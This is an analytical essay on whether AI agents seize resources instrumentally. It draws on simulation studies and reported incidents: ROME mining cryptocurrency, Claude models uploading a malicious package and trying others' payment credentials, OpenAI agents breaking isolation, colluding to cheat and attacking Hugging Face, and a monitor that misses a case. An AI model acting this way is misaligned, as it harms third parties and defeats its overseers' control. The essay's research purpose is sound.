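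Christiano argues that kindness in this sense probably isn't rare. Humans would devote much more than a millionth of their resources to the wishes of creatures too weak to threaten them, although evolution didn't select for this directly. Language models learn by imitating people, many of them kind, and developers reward them for at least appearing kind. He therefore finds it strange to be confident that an AI would have less than a millionth of our concern for the weak. Soares doubts that humans are kind in quite this way. He expects that if we met a young alien species, we would teach them the meaning of friendship instead of granting their wishes. An AI might likewise prefer to improve us into something we wouldn't recognise.

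A slight preference could also lead an AI to harm people. People feature so heavily in an AI's training that it might want to do something particular to them, such as rewiring their brains to make them approve of it. Greenblatt thinks such motives are unlikely and puts the chance that they would cause extinction at about 4%. Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay worry more about an AI that keeps people alive in conditions worse than death because it cares about them in the wrong way.

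Christiano's numbers show that the Earth's resources alone would give a patient, secure AI only a tiny reason to kill us, but not that it would have any reason to spare us. We would learn more about whether it would have one by studying what AI systems come to care about during training than by estimating the value of the Earth's resources more precisely.

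## How present AI systems treat resources

No existing AI system could dismantle the Earth, but AI agents already use computing power, money and other people's servers, so researchers can check how much they take and why. Suppose a company asks an agent to sort its customer records overnight on one computer, and the agent takes over a second computer from another department. This would be a small-scale case of what the conversion argument predicts if four things were true:

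- The agent took more than it needed to do the job.
- It took the extra because that made success quicker or more likely.
- Somebody else lost something as a result.
- Nobody had told it to.

An agent that seizes the computer without having any use for it has a fault or habit that agents with other goals may not share. If the manager had said "use whatever you can find", the agent was following an instruction, and we learn little about what it would do without one.

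### Keeping to a limited goal

A satiable goal protects people only if the AI keeps to it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two language models in four simple simulations. In one, the model harvested a renewable resource. In another, it had to keep a quantity near a target, as a body keeps its temperature steady, and in a third it had to do so for several quantities at once. The fourth had goods with no upper limit but diminishing returns. At every step, the model saw the current state and a score for its last action. Each test had ten trials of 100 steps.

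With diminishing returns, the best policy is to balance the goods. Suppose the score is $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$, where $a$ and $b$ are the amounts of two goods, and the model adds one unit of either at each step. After 100 steps, an even split scores about 14.1, while putting everything into one good scores 10.

The models often did well for many steps, and in some trials to the end. In others, a model pushed a quantity far past its target or gave up all its objectives except one, and it usually didn't recover. These failures happened long before the record of the trial became too long for the model to read. Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that the failures systematically resembled those of a runaway optimiser and weren't just incoherence.

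This is a problem for making AI safe by giving it a modest target, since the models seemed to understand the target and drifted away from it anyway. But it isn't instrumental acquisition, because the models took more and scored lower, whereas the paperclip machine takes steel to raise its score.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been imitating their own earlier moves, or falling back on maximising as a default. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) found some support for the first explanation in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. They gave agents a goal, then pressured them towards competing ones. All the models drifted to some degree, and drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns as the record of the task got longer. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens. Pihlakas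 and Kuriakose tested mostly in early 2025, so their results may not hold for today's much stronger models.

He, Li and colleagues looked for instrumental goals more directly in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), using a new benchmark called InstrumentalEval. They expected these goals to be more common in models trained directly by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward), such as OpenAI's o1, than in models trained on people's ratings of their answers. In early experiments, a model told to make money began pursuing self-replication, which nobody had requested but which could help it earn more. However, the test took nothing from anyone, and a model may produce such a plan because it recognises the kind of story it is in, as the Human Progress essay said of the blackmail test.

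### Five agents and a lake

Researchers have studied how AI systems treat shared resources mostly with GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. In its best-known version, five copies of a language model fish for 12 simulated months in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch, then discuss it. The remaining fish double each month, up to the lake's limit.

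If each agent takes 10 tons a month, 50 tons remain and the lake refills, so each agent catches 120 tons in a year. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and the agents catch nothing more. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models in the original study sustained the resource, and most failures came from not working out the long-term consequences of overfishing.

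This is overuse at others' expense, but it is weak evidence for instrumental convergence. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes each agent as having to balance its own goal of maximising consumption against the group's need to sustain the resource. *Theory of Scene* (2026) uses a variant that instructs every agent to maximise its long-run harvest. Catching as many fish as possible was therefore meant to be the agents' goal, and they failed at it by emptying the lake.

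More capable models may still overuse shared resources. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) studies agents that overuse a shared energy supply and treats the overuse as a failure of coordination. It cites experiments in which stronger reasoning didn't reliably lead to cooperation, and in which capable models failed to coordinate even when coordinating required no sacrifice.

A lake's survival also doesn't show that the agents fishing it are considerate. Suppose one agent took 46 tons every month and left the other four with one ton each. The total catch would still be 50 tons, so the lake would refill every time, and the greedy agent would have 552 tons after a year. A capable optimiser that needed fish would look after the lake, but that wouldn't give the other four a larger share.

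*Kant-Q* (2026) shows how much the outcome can depend on training. Its agents aren't language models, and they learned to fish by trial and error alone. When the researchers rewarded a group for its total catch, the fish stock lasted all 12 months and the agents caught 113 tons each on average, but they shared the fish unequally and exceeded their sustainable share in 16% of cases. With a method that learns a single action for all five agents, each caught 120 tons. None of these agents was trained on text about human greed or fairness, so the difference came from how the researchers set up the training.

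*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets language models write their own laws as short computer programs and vote on them. In the harshest setting, five agents shared a lake that couldn't feed them all. They readily drafted laws that would have saved the group by removing a member, then almost always voted them down. When agents did sacrifice others or themselves, they expressed ethical concern throughout. An indifferent optimiser would have no such reluctance. The agents may have learned this reluctance from human writing or later training, and it isn't fixed, since the researchers could steer it.

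### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

Agents have taken real resources as well as simulated fish. *Let It Flow* (2025) is the technical report on ROME, an AI agent for programming and similar work. The team that developed ROME used Alibaba's cloud service. Early one morning, a firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the team's training servers. The developers first suspected a break-in or a wrong setting, but their training records showed that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

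Among other things, the agent used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency, which took computing power away from training and raised the team's costs. It also opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine. None of this was part of its tasks or needed to complete them.

The mining was therefore at somebody else's expense and nobody had told the agent to do it, but it isn't clear that the mining served the task. The developers call such behaviour "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. The mining would be instrumental only if the coins were useful for something the agent was trying to achieve, and the report's account doesn't identify any such use. The agent may instead have been copying a familiar pattern, because people who break into servers often mine cryptocurrency on them and others write about it at length. The developers didn't test either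 explanation, and then built training examples that reward safe behaviour.

### Claude's search for a phone number

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which a model had to find a hidden piece of information. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Individual runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

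In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. It needed an account to do this, and an email address to open the account. To get a phone number for the email signup, it tried to pay with other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. When this failed, it found a free email service and continued with the upload.

This is a clearer case of instrumental acquisition than ROME's mining, because we can see that the model tried to get the money as a means to its task. Somebody else would have lost the money, and nobody had suggested getting any. But the model apparently sought only what the next step required, and stopped trying once it had found a free alternative. The argument predicts that a maximiser would go much further and keep taking money for as long as more of it could raise the chance of success.

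Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness, meaning a willingness to cause harm while narrowly pursuing a task, and to biased reasoning, because the models kept explaining away signs that the systems were real. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything and no goals beyond the assigned task.

Anthropic's researchers also reran the Mythos 5 incident from various points with edited evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real made the model more likely to admit that it might do harm, but didn't change its actions much. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a different incident, Claude Opus 4.7 knew that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed this. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. So both models gave some weight to other people's interests.

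Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other cases as severe. We can't calculate a rate from this, because in most of those records the model presumably had no opportunity to do anything similar.

### OpenAI's cooperating agents

OpenAI's 2026 incident involved many more agents. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate it for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, explains that 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. They formed large teams to cheat on their tasks, and 700 of them worked together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Cotra had previously assumed that a few agents had escaped separately.

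Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, reports that OpenAI's agents also took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. A neglected website isn't much of a resource by human standards, but it was useful to agents that needed a place to leave messages. This fits the earlier point that whether something is a resource depends on the agent's goal and techniques.

Patel (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* that in May, OpenAI was teaching one of its models to work in a team and not to give up, even on problems that seemed impossible. The model was meant for work such as disproving mathematical conjectures that had stood for decades. OpenAI had not encouraged it to use other people's systems.

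### Instrumental acquisition or too much persistence

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes OpenAI's agents as coordinating to "acquire resources and internet access". On this reading, the incidents are early examples of what the theory predicts. Developers did not have to make the agents want servers or accounts, because other people's property was useful for completing the difficult tasks the agents had been given.

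The incident also persuaded some sceptics, including the economist Joshua Gans. He had doubted that events would unfold as in the paperclip story and had argued that society should wait for evidence of harm before slowing AI down. In *It's worse* (2026), he writes that this evidence has arrived. He had committed in advance to changing his mind on such evidence, so his change of position is more informative than another warning from someone who already expected disaster.

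Others interpret the same events as over-persistence. Developers reward agents for finishing difficult tasks, so the agents learn to keep going when they should stop and report failure. Patel's account of the training and Anthropic's finding that its models never pursued anything beyond the exercise support this interpretation. Moody objects to the word "rogue", which he calls an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures the important issues.

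These readings overlap more than the people who hold them suggest. An agent that won't give up on a goal will look for resources to achieve it, and those resources often belong to someone else. Mythos 5's search for money was both persistent and a means to another goal. The two sides disagree about what would happen next. If over-persistence is a fault in particular training methods, developers can reduce it. If taking useful things follows from being good at achieving goals, the behaviour should return in new forms as systems improve, unless developers also give those systems a strong enough reason to hold back.

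Anthropic has some evidence that training makes models less likely to take harmful actions. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. That rate is still high, but the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody can tell from this how often they would do so in a real system.

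Brad Taylor argues in *Misguided power-seeking* (2026) that models may also seek power without any instrumental reason, either because they have learned to play a character who seeks power or because training has rewarded similar behaviour. Such a model might be excellent at hacking but poor at judging whether a hack serves any larger plan, so it could successfully carry out dangerous steps in a plan that had no chance of working. ROME's mining fits this explanation at least as well as it fits instrumental convergence.

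Training an AI to maximise its gains in one setting can make it more selfish in others. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a language model to maximise its winnings in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a partner who cooperates. The opponent was cooperative, so the model learned to betray it. Afterwards, the model also behaved more selfishly in unrelated tests, such as deciding how to divide money with another player, even though it was no longer being rewarded for doing so.

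### Whether models pursue one goal

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a 2026 essay that predictions of power-seeking AI depend on the hidden assumption that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He said Anthropic's researchers have found models to be much more psychologically complex. He also thinks that people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often neat arguments about them turn out to be wrong. He still considers power-seeking a real risk, but for less tidy reasons.

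One reader who defended Amodei imagined a programming agent that understands that taking over the world would raise its chance of finishing a program, but simply writes the program because it was trained to write code, not to maximise the probability that the code gets written. A critic replied that choosing actions by their consequences is so effective that somebody could always build a stronger system that does it. This may be right, but it depends on what developers choose to build, so it does not explain why the programming agent itself would be dangerous.

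Anthropic's incidents complicate Amodei's point. A model may have no lasting goal at all and still behave single-mindedly for the 34 hours a task takes. The complexity he describes was visible in the cases where a model stopped once it realised its target was real, but it was much harder to see in Mythos 5. A mixture of motives protects people only if the ones that favour restraint outweigh the others when it matters, as Turner's argument about AI psychology also implies.

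Arepo finds that the convergence thesis, on what he considers its best interpretation, describes AI behaviour much less well than a good high-level model should. He suspects that nobody can repair its definition, and he criticises its use in explaining the Hugging Face attack. He would replace it with a framework based more closely on evidence, and he worries that relying on the thesis could encourage warlike and nationalistic attitudes.

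The evidence partly supports him. Someone who knew only the convergence thesis wouldn't have predicted that models would overshoot targets they were supposed to hold, empty a lake they needed, or vote against removing a member when the lake couldn't feed everyone. But they might well have predicted that an agent stuck on a difficult task would try to get money, accounts and help from other agents. The thesis seems to work best for agents that pursue a difficult goal competently, which many of the agents in these tests didn't do.

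### What today's systems can't show

Present-day models may show restraint for lack of opportunity, since no experiment so far has put one in a position to take large amounts of resources safely.

Recklessness is also hard to extrapolate. A more capable system might read the evidence correctly and realise that the servers belong to somebody, then either stop or continue more carefully. Mythos 5 said it believed it was in a simulation, so its behaviour doesn't settle what a system that knew its situation was real would do.

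These agents also took only small quantities of processing time, some accounts and a website, none of which anyone needed to stay alive. A model that would take a server might still refuse to take a city's electricity if its training made it care much more about lives than property. It is just as unsafe to infer that a model that respects property in ordinary office work would do so elsewhere, since it may never have faced a task where breaking the rule would help very much.

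Developers may also come to train future systems less on human writing and much more by trial and error, which could shift the balance from imitation towards optimisation. Evidence about current language models would then be less useful for predicting how their successors behave.

### Measurements that would separate the readings

Researchers could distinguish the explanations by changing what the extra resource does. Suppose an agent can take over a second computer that belongs to someone else. In half the trials the computer would speed up the task, and in the other half the agent knows that it wouldn't. Let $f_1$ be the share of trials in which the agent takes the useful computer and $f_0$ the share in which it takes the useless one. The difference

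$$f_1 - f_0$$

measures how far the taking depends on usefulness. If an agent takes the useful computer in 30% of trials and the useless one in 2%, it is probably treating the computer as a means. If the figures are 30% and 28%, it probably has a habit of taking computers.

Other changes would separate acquisition for small gains from persistence when stuck:

| Change to the test | Agent that takes whatever helps | Agent that won't give up | Agent that imitates |
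|---|---|---|---|
| The extra resource can't help | Leaves it | Mostly leaves it | Often takes it anyway |
| Permitted methods already work 99.9% of the time | Still takes it for a small gain | Leaves it | Takes it about as often as before |
| The resource is something invented for the test | Takes it after learning what it does | Takes it if stuck | Takes it much less often |

An invented resource is a useful way to test whether "a better use for matter" is a human-centred idea. Language models are trained on many stories in which ambitious people seize money and computers, but on none about a made-up substance whose use is described only in the rules of the experiment. If a model infers from those rules that the substance helps and takes it from another agent, it isn't copying a human idea of what is valuable.

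Researchers could also measure how much harm to others an agent will accept for a given gain. They might hold the benefit of the second computer constant while raising its owner's loss from a minor delay to a cancelled operation. The loss at which the agent stops would give a rough estimate of the weight that matters in Theorem 3. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* has a suitable setting for this, a shared pool in which one agent has the formal right to take everything that is left. Researchers would also have to vary whether the agent has that right, because taking everything with permission is different from breaking a rule to do it.

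All these tests would be more informative if researchers repeated them on successive models, keeping the training methods as similar as possible. A rise in $f_1 - f_0$ with capability would support the prediction that instrumental acquisition will get worse, while a fall as developers improve their training would support the over-persistence explanation. The models would also have to be unable to recognise the tests, which is getting harder to ensure. Anthropic's monitors for reckless behaviour would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's stated reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.
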